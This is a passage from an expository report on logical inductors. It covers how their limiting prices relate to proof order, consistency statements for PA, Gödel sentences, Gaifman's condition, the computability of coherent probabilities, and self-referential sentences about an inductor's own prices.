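The limiting price can therefore depend on the proof order. A designer could aim for a limiting price of 0.9 if the process releases 1 + 1 = 2 before 1 + 2 = 3, and 0.1 if it does not. Either way, the result is a logical inductor for the process it reads. This does not show whether the original construction, without the extra trader, is sensitive to proof order.

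A designer can also avoid this dependence on order by using one inductor for pure logic and conditioning its daily prices on the theorems of PA. If the list of theorems is efficiently computable, Garrabrant and colleagues' Affine Coherence theorem implies that the day-n prices of T_n and "x and T_n" approach the same values as their limiting prices do. The conditional price of x therefore approaches the limit of P(x and T_n) / P(T_n) under the limiting prices, which is the same for every order. By this argument, also derived here, logical inductors can be order-independent in the way Eisenstat's prior is.

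The speed of the deductive process need not affect the limiting prices either. *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* states that reading an ordinary inductor only on days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on gives an inductor that exponential-time traders cannot exploit. The new inductor's deductive process releases theorems correspondingly faster, but its limiting prices are the same as the original's.

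It is harder to determine how far the limits of two inductors can differ over all sentences at once. *universal inductors* asks whether, for any two universal inductors, there is a positive ε such that each one's limit gives every finite bit string at least ε times the probability that the other's limit gives it. The construction with the extra trader doesn't answer this, because it controls the price of only one sentence.

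## Consistency statements and sentences about the reasoner's own probabilities

A logical inductor for PA never becomes certain that PA is consistent, because that sentence is undecidable and so its probability converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. But for any length that a program can specify, the inductor does become confident that PA has no proof of a contradiction of that length.

### Contradictions of bounded length

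Let Con(k) be the sentence "no PA proof of 0 = 1 has k or fewer symbols". Only finitely many strings are that short, so if PA is consistent, it can prove Con(k) for any particular k by checking each string. For large k, a proof by this method is far too long to write down.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for every computable function f, however fast it grows, the day-n probability of Con(f(n)) approaches 1 as n grows. The sentence Con(f(n)) stays short even when f(n) is very large, because it contains the definition of f and the number n rather than the digits of f(n).

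This is a case of the earlier result about properties that PA proves separately for each number. If these sentences stayed underpriced, a trader could buy one share at a time, wait for each proof, and gain without limit while risking less than a dollar. Each payment might take longer than the age of the universe to arrive, but the definition of exploitation sets no time limit.

The same argument works for any consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, including theories stronger than PA. If set theory is consistent, the probability that a logical inductor for PA assigns to "set theory has no proof of a contradiction in f(n) or fewer symbols" approaches 1 as n grows.

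A reasoner could achieve this much by assuming that every theory is consistent until it sees a contradiction. The inductor can also learn to doubt inconsistent theories before it sees a contradiction. If an efficient program lists inconsistent theories, the inductor's day-n probability that the nth theory is consistent approaches 0 as n grows, even when the shortest contradictions are much too long to find by day n.

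Similar results hold for programs in general. If every program on an efficiently computable list halts, the day-n probability that the nth program halts approaches 1, however long it takes. If none of them halts, the day-n probability that the nth program halts within f(n) steps approaches 0, even if PA cannot prove that the programs run forever, as with a program that searches for a contradiction in PA.

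### The unbounded claim and the Gödel sentence

"PA is consistent" means that Con(k) holds for every k. Each Con(k) has a limiting price of 1, but "PA is consistent" has a limiting price below 1. If that price is 0.7, the extensions that contain "PA is inconsistent" have 0.3 of the weight, because the limiting prices are a mixture of complete consistent extensions of PA. These extensions also contain Con(1), Con(2) and so on, so their models contain a proof of 0 = 1 whose length is a nonstandard number.

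The Gödel sentence G has the same limiting price as "PA is consistent" because PA proves that the two are equivalent. PA proves that G is equivalent to "PA does not prove G". *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* explains that no advanced mathematics is needed to prove that a consistent theory cannot prove its own Gödel sentence. PA can carry out this proof, so it proves "if PA is consistent, then G". Conversely, PA proves that an inconsistent theory proves everything, including G, so it also proves "if G, then PA is consistent".

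The probability of G stays below 1 as long as PA is consistent, because PA then cannot prove G. It stays above 0 only if PA does not refute G, which Gödel derived from the stronger assumption that PA is ω-consistent. A theory is ω-consistent if it never proves that some number has a property while also proving, for each particular number, that it does not.

In the earlier chain of theories, which starts from PA, each theory adds the consistency of the one before. If they are all consistent, the limiting prices of their consistency statements fall at every step but never go below some positive number. The prices fall because, by Gödel's second theorem, PA does not rule out that one theory in the chain is consistent and the next is not, so Non-Dogmatism gives that combination a positive price. The lower bound follows from Uniform Non-Dogmatism, because a program can list the consistency statements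 and they are jointly consistent with PA.

### Gaifman's condition

The inductor accepts every finite part of the claim that PA is consistent but remains uncertain about the whole claim. A mathematician might find this odd and think the inductor should be more confident. Garrabrant and colleagues consider the uncertainty useful because it lets the inductor condition safely on any sentence consistent with PA, including "PA is inconsistent". They also accept the objection that their results on finite consistency concern computations that search for contradictions, not the axioms in general.

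Gaifman's condition would remove the doubt by making the probability of a universal claim equal the limit of the probabilities of its finite parts. Mercier and colleagues show that the condition follows from a common assumption in inductive logic, that every object has a name in a list such as 0, 1, 2, … Under this assumption, "some number has F" is true exactly when F holds of 0, or 1, or 2, and so on, so its probability is the limit of the probabilities that F holds of at least one of the first n numbers. The assumption is natural for someone who observes a sequence of swans and takes "all swans are white" to mean that the first is white, the second is white, and so on.

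But arithmetic cannot define an assignment that meets this condition, because the assignment would give every true sentence probability 1, as Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir knew in 1982. They proposed calling an assignment definable if arithmetic can define its values on observation sentences without quantifiers, such as "the fiftieth individual is a white swan". Mercier and colleagues object that these sentences use nothing from arithmetic except names for numbers, so the proposal removes the reason for including arithmetic in the language.

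They also consider covering only sentences of limited complexity, but reject this as far too restrictive. Under that limit, a computable assignment could cover only sentences in which every quantifier has an upper bound, as in "every number below 1,000 has F".

Gaifman's condition also conflicts with non-dogmatism. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) notes that Gaifman's condition is incompatible with giving positive probability to every satisfiable sentence, meaning every sentence true in some structure, but compatible with a weaker requirement. For example, "PA is inconsistent" is true in some structures that satisfy PA, but it has probability 0 under Gaifman's condition.

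### The complexity of PA-coherent probabilities

If Gaifman's condition is not required, PA-coherent probabilities can be defined in arithmetic. Mercier and colleagues place the simplest of them in the class Δ₂, and a program can compute these only in the limit.

The construction uses an observation by the logician Solomon Feferman. It goes through all sentences in order, adding each one to PA, or its negation if PA and the earlier choices refute it. No program can always determine whether a refutation exists, but a program can add each sentence provisionally and revise the choice if it finds a refutation. Each choice changes only finitely many times, so the program's choices converge to a complete consistent extension of PA.

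Assigning probability 1 to every sentence in this extension gives a PA-coherent assignment, but conditioning cannot change it because every probability is 0 or 1. Mercier and colleagues therefore mix finitely many such extensions, for example two with weight 1/2 each, which allows conditioning to change some probabilities.

A finite mixture still gives some undecidable sentences probability 0, though the paper does not discuss this. For example, there are eleven undecidable sentences of which PA proves that exactly one is true. In a mixture of ten extensions, each extension contains exactly one of these sentences, so at least one sentence is in none of the extensions and gets probability 0. The limiting prices of a logical inductor give every undecidable sentence positive probability. Like the limits of Eisenstat's reasoner, they are in Δ₂, because they are limits of computable prices.

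The two simpler classes, Σ₁ and Π₁, contain the probability assignments that a program can approximate from below and from above, respectively. Mercier and colleagues' proof that no PA-coherent assignment is in Σ₁ also rules out Π₁, because an approximation from either side would make the assignment computable, and no PA-coherent assignment is computable. Suppose a program could produce rising lower bounds that converge to the probability of each sentence. Because P(x) + P(not x) = 1, a lower bound of 0.29 for "not x" is an upper bound of 0.71 for x. The program could therefore compute P(x) to any precision from its converging upper and lower bounds.

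### Believing every true Π₁ sentence

A reasoner might keep only part of Gaifman's condition and aim to become certain of every true Π₁ sentence. A Π₁ sentence says that every number has a particular property that a machine can check. "PA is consistent" is one, and so is Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If a Π₁ sentence is false, a search will eventually find a counterexample.

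A Π₂ sentence says that for every number n there is a number m such that n and m satisfy a relation that a machine can check. For example, the twin prime conjecture says that for every n there is a larger prime m such that m + 2 is also prime. A finite search cannot in general refute a Π₂ sentence, because failing to find a suitable m doesn't show that none exists.

Will Sawin and Demski studied this aim at a workshop in July 2013. Their report, which MIRI released in December 2014, shows that if computable probabilities converge to 1 on every true Π₁ sentence and have some plausible coherence properties, they must assign "arbitrarily low limiting probabilities" to some short true Π₂ sentences.

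The following proof, derived here, shows why. By Gödel's method of self-reference, there is a sentence S that says:

*For every k above 0, there is a day n, no earlier than day k, on which the reasoner gives S a probability below 1/k.*

A machine can check the reasoner's probability on any given day, so S is a Π₂ sentence.

1. Suppose S is false. Then for some k, the probability of S is at least 1/k on every day from day k onwards.
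2. The statement that it stays this high is a true Π₁ sentence, so its limiting probability is 1.
3. That statement implies that S is false, so the limiting probability of S must be 0. This contradicts step 1.

S is therefore true, which means its probability falls below every positive threshold. Since the probability converges, its limit is 0, so the reasoner becomes certain in the limit that a true sentence is false.

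The only coherence the proof requires is that when the probability of one sentence approaches 1, the probability of any sentence it refutes approaches 0. If the limiting probabilities must be fully PA-coherent, no computable reasoner can become certain of every true Π₁ sentence. The proof of this impossibility, also derived here, resembles the earlier argument about the consistent guessing problem.

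Suppose there were such a reasoner, and let E be a program that can determine whether any ordinary program halts. E obtains a copy of its own code and searches for a day after which the reasoner's probability for "E returns true" never moves more than 1/8 from that day's value. E can check whether a day qualifies because a search for a larger move is an ordinary program that either halts or runs forever. Some day qualifies because the probability converges. E then returns "true" if that day's probability is below 1/2, and "false" otherwise.

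E's result depends on finitely many facts about whether particular programs halt. If a program halts, PA can prove that it does. If a program runs forever, the statement that it runs forever is a true Π₁ sentence, so it has limiting probability 1. E's result follows from these facts, so the true statement of that result also has limiting probability 1. But if E returned "true", the limiting probability of "E returns true" would be at most 5/8, and if E returned "false", that probability would be at least 3/8 when it would have to be 0. So no such reasoner exists.

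Every computable reasoner with PA-coherent limits stays uncertain of some true Π₁ sentence, so the doubt about consistency is not specific to logical inductors. A designer can make the probability of a particular sentence converge to 1, for example by adding "PA is consistent" as an axiom, but other true Π₁ sentences will still have limits below 1. Garrabrant and colleagues cite Sawin and Demski's result as ruling out any computable approximation to the method in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*.

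Assuming that PA proves only true sentences, S is false for a logical inductor. If PA refuted S, the price of S would approach 0, which would make S true. So PA does not refute S, and by Non-Dogmatism the limiting price of S is above 0. The price therefore stays above some 1/k from some time on, which makes S false. For that k and that time, the statement that the price stays above 1/k is a true Π₁ sentence with a limiting price below 1. The inductor avoids certainty that a true Π₂ sentence is false by remaining unsure of some true Π₁ sentences.

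### A sentence about its own price

Prices are the results of computations, so PA can express statements about them. Garrabrant and colleagues study a sentence for each day n that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below some fixed p. If p is 0.8, every possible price looks like a mistake:

| Price on day n | Truth value | Profitable trade | Gain per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.70 | True | Buy | $0.30 |
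| $0.79 | True | Buy | $0.21 |
| $0.80 | False | Sell | $0.80 |
| $0.90 | False | Sell | $0.90 |

A trader that bought at any price below 80 cents and sold at any other price would profit every time. The definition of a logical inductor excludes this trader by requiring trades to change continuously with the price. A trader that switches continuously from buying to selling near 80 cents must do neither at some price in between.

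Continuous traders can still profit if prices differ from 80 cents by more than a fixed margin infinitely often. If the day-n price were below 78 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy a full share below 78 cents, a smaller fraction as the price rose to 79 cents, and nothing above that. Every sentence it bought would be true, so it would gain at least 22 cents on each full share. A similar trader could profit by selling if the price were above 82 cents infinitely often. The same argument works for any other margin, so the day-n price approaches 80 cents.

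The price may be above or below 80 cents, but by an ever smaller margin. The share of these sentences that are true comes arbitrarily close to 80% infinitely often, and no efficient trader can find a bias in the prices to exploit.

*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* discusses an earlier version of the problem, the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%". Under a principle proposed by Christiano, if a probability lies strictly between two numbers, the reasoner is certain that it does. If the reasoner gave the sentence less than 30%, it would be certain of this and so would have to believe the sentence. If it gave the sentence more than 30%, it would have to reject the sentence. Both cases are contradictory, so the probability must be exactly 30%. The principle makes the reasoner certain that the probability is between 29.9% and 30.1%, but not that it is exactly 30%.

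PA decides the paradoxical sentence for day n, because the computation of that day's prices finishes and PA can prove whether the sentence's price was below p. The price then moves to 0 or 1. By contrast, no finite computation shows that PA has no proof of the Gödel sentence.

A sentence about an inductor's prices on infinitely many days can be undecidable, as an example constructed for this report shows. Let L be the sentence "the price of L is below 0.5 on infinitely many days." If PA proved L, the price would approach 1, so L would be false. If PA refuted L, the price would approach 0, so L would be true. L is therefore undecidable, again assuming that PA proves only true sentences.

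The price of L does not have to approach 50 cents. The extra trader that can steer the price of an undecidable sentence towards any chosen value also works on L, provided it stops trading if the theorems ever settle L. Aiming for 90 cents keeps the price above 50 cents, which makes L false, while aiming for 10 cents makes L true. In both cases the price favors the wrong answer, and it is never corrected because no theorem settles L.

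### Knowing and trusting its own prices

A logical inductor learns to report its own current prices accurately. Suppose the price of "PA is consistent" settles at 0.7. Each day, the inductor also prices the sentence "today's price of 'PA is consistent' is between 0.6 and 0.8". The prices of these sentences approach 1, by the Introspection theorem. If "PA is consistent" settled at 0.9 instead, their prices would approach 0.

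The theorem applies to any efficiently computable sequence of sentences, with a margin around each endpoint that shrinks over time. It does not cover prices inside that margin, and this exception prevents a contradiction with the paradoxical sentences. It also gives no computable date by which the reports become accurate. It does not show that the inductor's reports about its limiting prices are accurate, because a statement about a limit concerns infinitely many days and may be undecidable, as L is.

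Another theorem, No Expected Net Update, says that as n grows, the inductor's day-n probability for a sentence approaches the value it expects, on day n, that probability to have on a later day. The later day can be any that a program can compute, such as day 2^n. In the long run, the inductor cannot keep predicting that its probability for a sentence will rise without raising it now.

The Self-Trust theorem is roughly that if the inductor learned it would later give a sentence a probability above 95%, it would now give that sentence a probability of at least about 95%. This resembles Demski's strong plan-endorsement, in which an earlier self would adopt its later self's probabilities if it learned them.

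Self-Trust does not hold for conditions with a sharp cutoff. One counterexample is a paradoxical sentence that is true exactly when the inductor's probability for it on a later day is below 50%. If the inductor learned that this later probability would be at least 50%, it should conclude that the sentence is false, even though it would still assign the sentence at least 50% on the later day. The theorem therefore uses a condition that phases in gradually just above the cutoff. If the inductor learned only that the later probability would be extremely close to 50%, its current probability for the sentence would be about 50%.

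Self-Trust also does not guarantee that the inductor's later beliefs will be true. It relates today's probabilities to those of a later day, and both can be wrong about an undecidable sentence. If the probability of "PA is consistent" settles at 0.7, the inductor can know that value and expect it to stay there, but this gives it no further evidence about whether PA is consistent.
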